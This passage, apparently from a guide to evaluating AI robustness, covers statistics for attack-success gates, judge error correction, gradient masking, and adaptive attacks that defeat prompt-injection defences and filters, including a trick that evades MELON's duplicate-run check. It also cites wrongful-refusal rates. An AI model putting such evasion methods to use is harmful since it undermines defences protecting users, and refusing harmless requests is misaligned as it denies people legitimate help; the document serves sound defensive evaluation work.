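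Wrongful refusals can matter even when they are rare. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.5 refused 99.78% of clearly harmful requests in another of Anthropic's tests. This left almost no room to improve, and he argues that the refusal rate on harmless requests had become the real test. That rate was 0.23%, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. He still considers it acceptable, since the test used potentially sensitive topics.

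Safeguards around the model also need to be tested for both robustness and accuracy. When Anthropic updated the safeguards for its browser products, attacks succeeded in slightly more of the 389 scenarios. For Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one scenario to three, which could easily be chance. With the same update, the false alarm rate in real traffic fell to a fifteenth of its previous level. Someone who saw only the attack results would have thought the update made the safeguards slightly worse. But the card doesn't give the actual false alarm rates, and a fifteenfold fall from 3% of requests would matter far more to users than one from 0.03%.

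System B's confirmation step neither refuses a task nor completes it, so the team should also record how many questions the assistant asks for each task it finishes. A user who has to approve forty messages a day will soon approve them without reading, including any that a stranger wrote.

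## Sample size and the pass mark

Suppose System B's developers have reduced its ASR per attempt from 8% and now want a gate that holds it to 1%. For each new version, the pipeline makes 200 attempts, each in a different scenario. Two successes in 200 is exactly 1%, so a third success fails the build. However, 200 attempts are too few to measure such a rare event precisely, so whether a version passes often depends on luck.

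### How often the gate gets it wrong

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is the chance of 0, 1 or 2 successes:

P(pass) = (1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸

The 19,900 is the number of ways to choose two attempts out of 200. The results for a few invented versions are:

| True ASR | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 68% | 32% |
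| 2% | 24% | 76% |
| 4% | 1% | 99% |

A version exactly at the limit fails about 32% of the time, so developers would needlessly investigate about one in three such builds. A version with twice the permitted ASR (2%) passes about 24% of the time. Failing the build at the fourth successful attack instead of the third would cut false alarms to 14%, but the 2% version would then pass 43% of the time.

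Only more attempts can reduce both errors. With 1,000 attempts and a fail mark of 15 successes, the 1% version fails about 8% of the time and the 2% version passes about 10% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, 1,000 attempts take ten minutes and cost $20, but writing 1,000 different scenarios is much harder.

Comparing two versions takes more attempts still. The team first chooses a *significance level*, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The usual approximation for the number of attempts per version is

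n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell 2% from 4%, the team needs 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per version. With 200 per version, it would notice the doubling only about one time in five. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation, and it can also run simulations for cases where the two versions tend to fail on the same items.

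The required sample sizes can be prohibitive for agents that are expensive to run. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in a success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Confidence intervals and the meaning of zero

A single percentage doesn't show how much data it is based on, so the report should also give a *confidence interval*. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

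The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. For 3 successes in 200 attempts, the interval runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, although a success rate cannot be negative. For 0 successes, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and suggests certainty.

The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*:

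[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, 3 successes in 200 give a range from 0.5% to 4.3%. The gate would fail this version, although its true ASR might be half or four times the limit.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook method, but most of its examples have thousands of questions and scores far from zero. For attack rates, the number of successful attacks matters as much as the number of attempts. At a 1% success rate, even 1,000 attempts yield only about 10 successes, so the Wilson interval is the safer default for System B.

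When no attack succeeds, the team can work out the upper limit directly. If the true ASR is p, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a supplier reports no successes in 129 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ASR is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%, so an attack that works once in 44 attempts is still consistent with the result. A two-sided 95% interval divides the 5% between its two ends, which raises the upper bound to about 2.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the ASR is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials without a success. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000.

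### Repeated attempts on one scenario

The calculations so far assume that every attempt is independent. A team with only 20 scenarios may reach 200 attempts by running each one 10 times. But scenarios differ in difficulty, so repeating one adds less information than trying a new one.

Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho). It is 0 if attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m attempts per scenario, the effective number of attempts is

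n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the 200 attempts are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent attempts. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the true ASR is roughly 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent attempts. Spreading the 200 attempts over 100 scenarios would make them equivalent to about 154 independent attempts. Extra attempts at the original 20 scenarios would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 20/0.3, or about 67.

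Clustering also makes the gate more likely to pass a version that should fail. Under the beta-binomial, a common model in which scenarios differ in difficulty, a version with a true ASR of 2% passes the 200-attempt gate about 44% of the time instead of 24%. Most successful attacks fall in a few vulnerable scenarios, and a set of 20 scenarios may include none of them.

Effects of this size occur in real tests. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which account for similarities between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions.

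Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. For System B's regression suite, the team mostly wants to know whether these particular attacks work more often than before, and repeating the attacks is a good way to find out. A claim about hidden instructions in general needs more scenarios.

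### Kinds of pass mark

An *absolute limit*, such as an ASR of 1%, is easy to explain and doesn't change from release to release. But the team must decide whether a version should pass when the evidence is thin. The 200-attempt gate lets it pass, because it blocks a version only when the observed rate is over the limit. A stricter gate passes a version only if the upper bound is below 1%, which takes 299 attempts with no successes or 473 with one. This gate would fail many good versions. With 299 attempts and no successes allowed, a version with a true ASR of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. The stricter gate suits a release that could do serious harm, provided the team can run enough attempts for good versions to pass.

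A *relative* pass mark requires no significant worsening since the last release. The team can use it without agreeing on an acceptable rate, and it suits checking whether a proposed change did any damage. However, it is easy to meet with a small test, which seldom finds a significant difference. The team should therefore set the largest increase it will accept, say one percentage point, and pass the version only if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses bounds fixed in advance to decide whether two versions are equivalent.

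Relative pass marks also let robustness decline slowly. If five releases in a row each add half a point, System B's ASR goes from 1% to 3.5% without any release breaking a one-point rule. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as the latest one prevents this.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) simulated a relative gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It compared two rules on versions whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points. The simple rule released a version if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old version's. The paper's own rule sent a version to a human reviewer if it calculated at least a 40% probability that the true rate had fallen by more than 3 points.

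With 200 test cases, the simple rule released 29.3% of the worse versions and the researchers' rule released 22.2%. But the researchers' rule also held back 23.8% of unchanged versions, compared with 17.9% for the simple rule. With a review threshold of 50%, their rule was sometimes no better than the simple one at catching worse versions. The data are synthetic and the researchers were testing their own product, but the results are still a reason to be cautious about small test sets, because both rules released more than a fifth of the worse versions.

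A *zero tolerance* rule blocks a release if an attack even once causes an outcome that the team has named in advance. For System B, these outcomes might include sending a password to a stranger or turning off two-factor authentication. Zeloni and colleagues apply such a rule to leaks of secrets, among other failures, and it blocks the release even if somebody has mistakenly configured that check as informational. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires every safety case to pass all of its repeated trials, and suggests three to five trials per case.

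Under a zero-tolerance rule, a shorter test is easier to pass. An attack that works 10% of the time will go undetected in five trials 59% of the time, while a test with 1,000 attempts will fail 63% of versions in which the outcome occurs once in a thousand attempts. A team under pressure could therefore improve its results by testing less, so the rule has to set a minimum number of attempts. The list of outcomes it covers should also be short, because someone will soon override a gate that nearly always fails.

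System B can use all three pass marks. The relative mark applies to proposed changes, the absolute limit to release candidates, and zero tolerance to the named outcomes in every tier.

### Comparing versions in pairs

If both versions face the same scenarios, the team can compare them scenario by scenario. This removes much of the noise, because a scenario that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Suppose the team makes one attempt per scenario on the old and new versions of System B:

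| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 376 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 10 |

The ASR has risen from 12/400 (3.0%) to 22/400 (5.5%). A test that treats the two runs as unrelated gives a p-value of about 8%, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally robust. By this test, the increase is not significant at the 5% level.

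McNemar's test, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends for pass or fail results, ignores the 386 scenarios where the versions did equally well or badly. It looks only at the 14 where they differed. If neither version were worse, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

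where 91, 14 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 and 14 heads in 14 tosses. The same data are now good evidence that the new version is worse.

With several attempts per scenario, the team can calculate the change in success rate for each scenario and average the changes. To get an interval, it repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random from the results and recalculates the average. It draws whole scenarios because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for the same reason, as its questions each appear in several wordings.

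That method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. System B's team can run its gate twenty or thirty times on an unchanged version. If far more than 5% of these runs show a significant worsening, something is wrong with the statistics or the test environment.

### Reruns that add evidence

Developers tend to rerun failed builds, which defeats this gate even though it is often reasonable in ordinary software. A version of System B with a true ASR of 2% passes the 200-attempt test 24% of the time. If developers may keep the best of three runs, it passes 55% of the time, and with the best of five it passes 74% of the time.

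A rerun is legitimate if the first run was broken, for example because the test mail server crashed. Whoever decides this should rely on the server logs, without knowing the attack results, and should apply the same rule to runs that passed. Missing results must never count as a pass. Zeloni and colleagues use a separate verdict, "not evaluable", for cases with no usable evidence.

More attempts are also legitimate if the team adds them to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) and a *sequential test*, which continues until the evidence is strong enough. For System B, the test could weigh a true ASR of 2% against one of 1%:

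1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a successful attack, multiply the ratio by 0.02/0.01, which is 2. After a failed attack, multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.
3. Fail the version if the ratio reaches 9, and pass it if the ratio falls to 1/9. Otherwise, make another attempt in a new scenario.

These stopping points keep the chance of failing a version that 1% of attacks defeat, and the chance of passing one that 2% defeat, to about 10% each. A version that resists every attack passes after 217 attempts, and each successful attack adds about 68 more. On average, the test takes roughly 560 attempts at the 1% rate and 450 at the 2% rate, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 940. Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, 78%, from trials of his own tool.

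The team must choose the stopping points beforehand. If it checks an ordinary confidence interval after every attempt and stops as soon as the interval looks good, that is another way of retrying until the system passes. For the weekly checks on the live system, which have no natural end, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often the team looks at it.

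### Many tests at once

System B's pipeline might run 20 separate comparisons, one for each channel and attacker goal. If nothing has changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the developers would soon stop trusting the gate.

*Holm's method* limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging results until it reaches a p-value that is too large. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20 and so on, then flags every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, Holm flags one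 result and Benjamini-Hochberg flags two.

Holm suits a gate that blocks merges, where a false alarm stops everybody's work, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits the nightly run, which only produces a list for someone to investigate. *evalci* applies either method across every comparison in the run, so nobody can correct only for the comparisons they chose to report. Either correction makes real problems harder to detect, so the team should not apply it to zero-tolerance outcomes, where one confirmed successful attack is enough to fail the test.

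### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the judge is right about which attacks succeeded. A judge has two error rates. Its *sensitivity* is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it correctly clears. If the true ASR is θ (theta), the observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

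Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of attempts on System B as successful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected ASR is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. In 1,000 attempts, about 11 attacks succeed and the judge catches 10 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 989 failures, so about two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

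The false alarms dominate because the judge has so many failed attacks to misclassify. Even a version of System B that resisted every attack would show an ASR of 2% with this judge and fail a 1% limit. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the judge's errors are independent, that version's ASR at 25 attempts would appear to be 40%, since 1 − 0.98²⁵ is 0.40. If the true ASR were above about 17%, this judge would underestimate it instead.

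The corrected ASR depends heavily on the estimates of the judge's error rates. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected ASR would be zero, and at 99% it would be 2.2%. Suppose the team measured specificity on 200 failed attacks that people had labelled, and sensitivity on 100 successful ones. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the corrected ASR, with roughly three-quarters of the variance coming from the specificity estimate. Labelling more failed attacks would therefore reduce the standard error far more than labelling more successes or running more attempts.

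*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. A true limit of 1% becomes an observed limit of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. The method then lowers the observed limit to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge. With the same labelled sets and 1,000 attempts, the observed rate would have to be below about 1.05%. Even a perfect version could hardly achieve this, because 2% of its results would be false alarms. The team would need a better judge or many more labels before this test could certify any version.

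Error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that they don't in general transfer between agents, because a judge's errors can depend on the records it reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on more than 6,000 human-labelled replies to jailbreak attempts and found the judges only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all of these replies, so they were harder to judge than an ordinary mixture, and the finding probably overstates how bad the judges are in general use. It still applies to flagged replies, which determine the measured ASR when it is low.

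In the same study, one attack generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. On one model, it appeared to be the strongest of the attacks compared, but it was the weakest after correction for the judge's false alarms. False alarms could also make the attacker model in System B's nightly run look stronger than it is.

Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some forbidden requests on which nearly all the judges agreed but were consistently wrong. Panels can still remove many doubtful cases. A five-judge panel in Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of apparent jailbreaks, depending on the model and attack. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. Including it made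 standard errors about two to three times as large in the tests of safety and political ideology in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

For System B, a script that checks the outbox avoids most of these problems, and the team should use one wherever the outcome allows it. Where a model has to judge, people can read every flagged transcript, because a low ASR means there are few of them. In the example, someone could read the 30 flagged transcripts out of 1,000 in an afternoon and find the 20 or so false alarms. The team should also read a random sample of the other 970, since the judge may have missed some successes. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, reports as a minimum the violations that a program can verify, adds the judge's findings in a separate figure, and gives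 the corrected rate as a check on both.

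## Checking that a pass is real

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for an attack that could never have worked. If the attack code is broken, a thousand failed attempts give a narrow interval around the wrong figure, and the build passes. A pass can also be false because the model has already learned the stored attacks, because hundreds of them are the same attack reworded, or because the pipeline tested something other than the system users get.

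### When gradients mislead the attack

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss. In *gradient masking*, a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. As *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains, a defence that relies on masking exploits a weakness in some attacks and leaves the adversarial examples in place. Developers often mask gradients by accident.

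*REGroup* (2020) describes vanishing, shattered and stochastic gradients, and System A could have any of them:

- **Vanishing.** The classifier is so confident that the gradient is close to zero, which is the problem APGD-DLR was designed to avoid.
- **Shattered.** The software rounds every pixel to a multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change of 8 steps can still push a pixel into the next band. An attacker can keep the rounding when running the model and ignore it when calculating the gradient.
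- **Stochastic.** The software resizes each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. An attacker can average over many random sizes.

Researchers learned about masking by breaking each other's defences. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from one 2018 conference, as Talluri recounts in *AUTO-ART* (2026), and Tramèr and colleagues published more such attacks in 2020. The 2018 work also listed how attacks should behave if the gradients are sound. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) contains a worked example in which the researchers checked their own defended image classifier. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 steps unless the table gives another limit.

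| Attack | Accuracy left | What would suggest masking |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 76.81% | A result no higher than with 40 steps |
| PGD, 40 steps | 44.83% | (the reference result) |
| PGD images made on a different model | 70.13% | A result below 44.83% |
| PGD with limits of 16, 32 and 64 | 26.59%, 14.66%, 8.12% | A result that stays level or rises |
| PGD with no effective limit | 0% | A result clearly above zero |
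| 100,000 random changes to each image that survived PGD | No new errors | New errors |

The model passed every check, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39.43%, more than 5 points below the PGD result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers, warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler fault that standard signs of masking may not reveal, in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the attack in a poor direction. According to Talluri, an attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

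Varying the number of PGD steps provides two checks. Going from one step to 20 should make the attack much stronger. If it doesn't, the attack is probably following unreliable gradients. Going from 20 steps to 40 should change little. If accuracy is still falling at 40 steps, the pipeline has been stopping the attack too early.

System A's nightly run already includes a good test for masking, because it runs Square only on the photographs that PGD failed to break. If 640 photographs remain, it is unremarkable for Square to break 10 of them, but 200 would mean that PGD has been missing weaknesses a cruder method can find. The checklist recommends comparing the two attacks image by image because averages can hide the photographs that Square breaks and PGD doesn't.

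Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples, most often because the model behaves randomly. The team can hold the random choices constant and rerun the attack. It can also train a similar model without the suspect defence, attack that model and try the resulting images on System A. If the developers trained System A on PGD images, they need a different attack for the test, because a model can adapt to the specific attack used in its training.

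### Attacks designed for the defence

Language models have no equivalent of the epsilon check, and their defences have followed the same pattern as those for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed lists of attacks or generic attacks with small budgets.

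The researchers' automated attacks all used a loop like the one in System B's attacker model, in which the scores of earlier prompts guide the next ones. They ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, and a genetic search in which an LLM rewrote the best prompts. They also held a contest for more than 500 people. For each defence, they picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

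| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks off text with delimiters; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
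| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, had a different test. The attack had to get past a detector and make the model do another task, such as checking a text for spam instead of judging its sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

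Meta-SecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and 96% of the adaptive ones. Attackers can also adapt to MELON, which repeats the agent's run with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool output, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. An attacker who knows this can add a line telling the model to ignore the hidden instructions if it is only writing a summary, so that the agent doesn't repeat those actions in the second run and MELON raises no alarm.

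These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the resources needed for a break, so 96% is not the chance that a stranger with 25 messages gets into System B. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table does not rank them. They think filters are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. But attackers can do better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

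*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of gap in a newer defence. SecOPD, which trains a model to act as it would without the injected text, let through an average of 0.52% of stock attacks in AgentDojo. Two automated searches of about 250 attempts per task hijacked the defended model in 15% and 30% of 40 tasks. These tasks were unusually vulnerable, so part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks.

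Their result for Meta-SecAlign reveals little about the defence because the attacker, a small LLM with 4 billion parameters, was too weak. The stronger of the two searches succeeded in only 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%), which looks much better than 96%, but it succeeded in only 7 of 40 (17.5%) when the model had no defence.

System B's team can check for this by running its attacker model with the safeguards switched off. If the attacker still fails, its failure against the full system is no evidence of security. The team should also give the attacker the filter's rules and the filter's score for each message, because otherwise the nightly run partly measures how well the attacker guesses them.

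### Suites that have gone stale or leaked

OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, from its GPT-6 Astra system card because recent models had saturated them. A smaller team can detect saturation by running its suite on an old version known to be weaker. If the old version scores as well as the new one, the suite doesn't measure the difference between them. It is still worth replaying at the first tier, where it might catch a sudden failure, but the team shouldn't present the score as evidence of progress.

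Leaks are harder to see, such as when someone adds the stored attacks to the training data or writes filter rules while looking at the suite. The usual sign is that the model resists stored attacks much better than new ones. To check how well its training generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. It also kept the attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak tests out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

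If System B's team copies this idea, it should report the two halves separately. Suppose the assistant resists 98% of attacks from the familiar attacker and 80% from the held-out one. A new attacker will then get through about ten times as often as the familiar one, which the 89% average doesn't show.

How much to hold out is a matter of judgement. New wording is the least demanding test, and a new technique, attacker or set of tasks is a better one. He et al. trained their models on one collection of tasks, AgentDyn, and tested them on two others. No test task appeared in training, but AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, one of the two test collections, and shares its general tools for e-mail, calendars, banking and files. Success on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence about an agent with unfamiliar tools.

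Another mistake is to compare two versions using only attacks that beat the old one. OpenAI says its older models' low scores on the fixed jailbreak tests are to be expected, because attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Suppose the March and April versions of System B each resist 90% of all possible attacks, but not the same 90%. The team collects 100 attacks that beat the March version. The April version resists about 90 of them, so resistance appears to rise from 0% to 90%, although neither version is more secure. To make the comparison fair, the team should also search for attacks that beat the April version and try them on the March version.

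For benchmarks, Talluri suggests *canary strings*, which are long random strings placed in the test files. A model that can complete one was almost certainly trained on the file. The file may still have leaked even if the model can't complete the string, since models don't memorise all their training data.

### Seven thousand attacks and few ideas

A large collection of attacks may contain very little variety. He et al. compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Both were run against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282.

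The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on. They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B, and used two retraining methods. One used reinforcement learning to reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and the other trained the model to imitate the actions it had taken when no attack was present. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

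| Model and retraining | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection produced the weaker agent. He and colleagues attribute this to *mode collapse*, in which a tool finds a trick that works and keeps reusing it. One trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both tools are meant to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

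Only the first row has a large difference; the other three differ by one or two tasks each. Even the large difference is uncertain. The gap between 19 and 11 failures in 40 tasks has a z-score of about 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level. A paired test would be better because both agents faced the same tasks, but its result depends on how many failures they shared. The p-value would be 0.8% if the agent trained on PISmith's attacks failed on the same 11 tasks plus 8 more, and about 20% if the two agents failed on entirely different tasks.

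The 40 tasks were also far from typical. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The count covers only the most successful single attack. Combining all three attacks, as robust accuracy does for System A, could raise the count but not lower it.

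A measure of attack technique gives more direct evidence for mode collapse. An LLM describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short dictionary of basic techniques. Another LLM then rates how fully the dictionary explains an attack from outside the collection, and the researchers convert its rating to a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving, or drifted down, after the first two of nine rounds. Both tools kept adding attacks, but the later ones added little to the range of techniques covered.

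PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, uses this score as a reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − explained)

The reward for a new attack is success × (1 − explained), where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and "explained" is the attack's score against the current dictionary. A working attack that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, while one that scores 0.2 gets 0.8. Failed attacks get nothing, so the tool can't raise its reward by generating nonsense. On Qwen3-4B, this method produced 8,299 working attacks, more than either rival, and retraining on them by reinforcement learning cut the worst result to 8 tasks in 40. A large collection of attacks is therefore not a disadvantage if the attacks are varied.

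He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the LLM's ratings against human ones, and that low variety may not be the only cause of the weaker agents. The study gives good reason to count techniques, but its exact scores are less reliable.

System B's team can do a simpler count without training anything. Each stored attack already has a label for its technique. If technique i makes up a share sᵢ of the suite, then

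effective number of techniques = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

In the earlier example, 300 of 400 stored attacks hide text in white letters. If the other 100 are spread evenly over ten techniques, the squared shares sum to 0.75² + 10 × 0.025², or about 0.57, and the effective number of techniques is 1/0.57, or about 1.8. By this measure, the suite's 11 techniques are slightly less varied than two equally common ones. If the number of attacks keeps rising and the effective number doesn't, the attacker model is repeating the same techniques.

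### Testing the wrong system

A test system can differ from the live one in ways that help it pass. Suppose the test mail server converts every message to plain text and drops anything in white letters. The hidden instruction never reaches the model, and the pipeline records a failed attack. For System A, a developer may leave the model in training mode, which randomly switches off parts of the network. PGD is then less effective because of randomness that the deployed classifier doesn't have.

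The manifest allows a partial check, since the hashes of the prompt, weights and settings should match between the test system and the live one. But matching files can still behave differently on different hardware or behind another mail server, so the team should also compare behaviour. It can send the same few hundred harmless inputs through both systems and compare what the model receives as well as what it answers. A marker in white letters among these inputs would have revealed the mail server's fault.

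The tested system sometimes differs from the deployed one on purpose. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the safeguards that surround it in production, and says that the results measure only one layer of protection.

An automated attacker may also fail on the real system for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which an LLM agent broke 75% of defences written as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' own code. Today's models would probably do better on both, but they might still fail on the real code only because they couldn't get the software to run.

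### How far Auto-ART can help

Talluri, an independent researcher, built Auto-ART, an open-source tool that automatically looks for false passes. It screens a model using mainly two numbers before the compute-heavy attacks start. It also tests the model under several distance measures and can fail a build.

One is meant to detect gradient masking. Talluri calls it FOSC and defines it as the average length of the loss gradient:

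FOSC = average over images of ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂

The tool treats a FOSC value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. This is odd, because a model whose gradients have vanished would score close to zero and not be flagged. Two other signals might catch it: a gap between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot under slight noise. But the full check needs two of the three signals, and a flat gradient may not react to noise, so the check could miss the masking. Talluri also notes that FOSC is less informative when a system has steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Such steps are a common source of masking.

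The other number, RDI, estimates robustness without running an attack. It compares the distance between classes in the model's internal representations with the spread within each class. For ten image classifiers, its ranking nearly matched AutoAttack's.

The evidence for both is thin. All ten models classify small CIFAR-10 images. FOSC flagged the two least robust models, but a model can have low robustness without masking its gradients. The 92% detection rate comes from 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, and Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach that rate on those same 12. Even without that problem, 11 detections in 12 would give a 95% Wilson interval from about 65% to 99%. The claim that RDI is 30 times faster than AutoAttack is hard to verify because the paper gives AutoAttack's running time as about 360 seconds in one place and between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds in another.

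The tests with several distance measures are more useful. Across the ten models, each model's worst result under any measure averaged 23.5 points below its result under the usual per-pixel limit. The gap depends on the epsilon chosen for each measure, but it reveals a weakness that a single-measure gate would miss.

System A's team could reasonably use Auto-ART's warnings as a reason to test more. It shouldn't skip an attack because the screening looks good.

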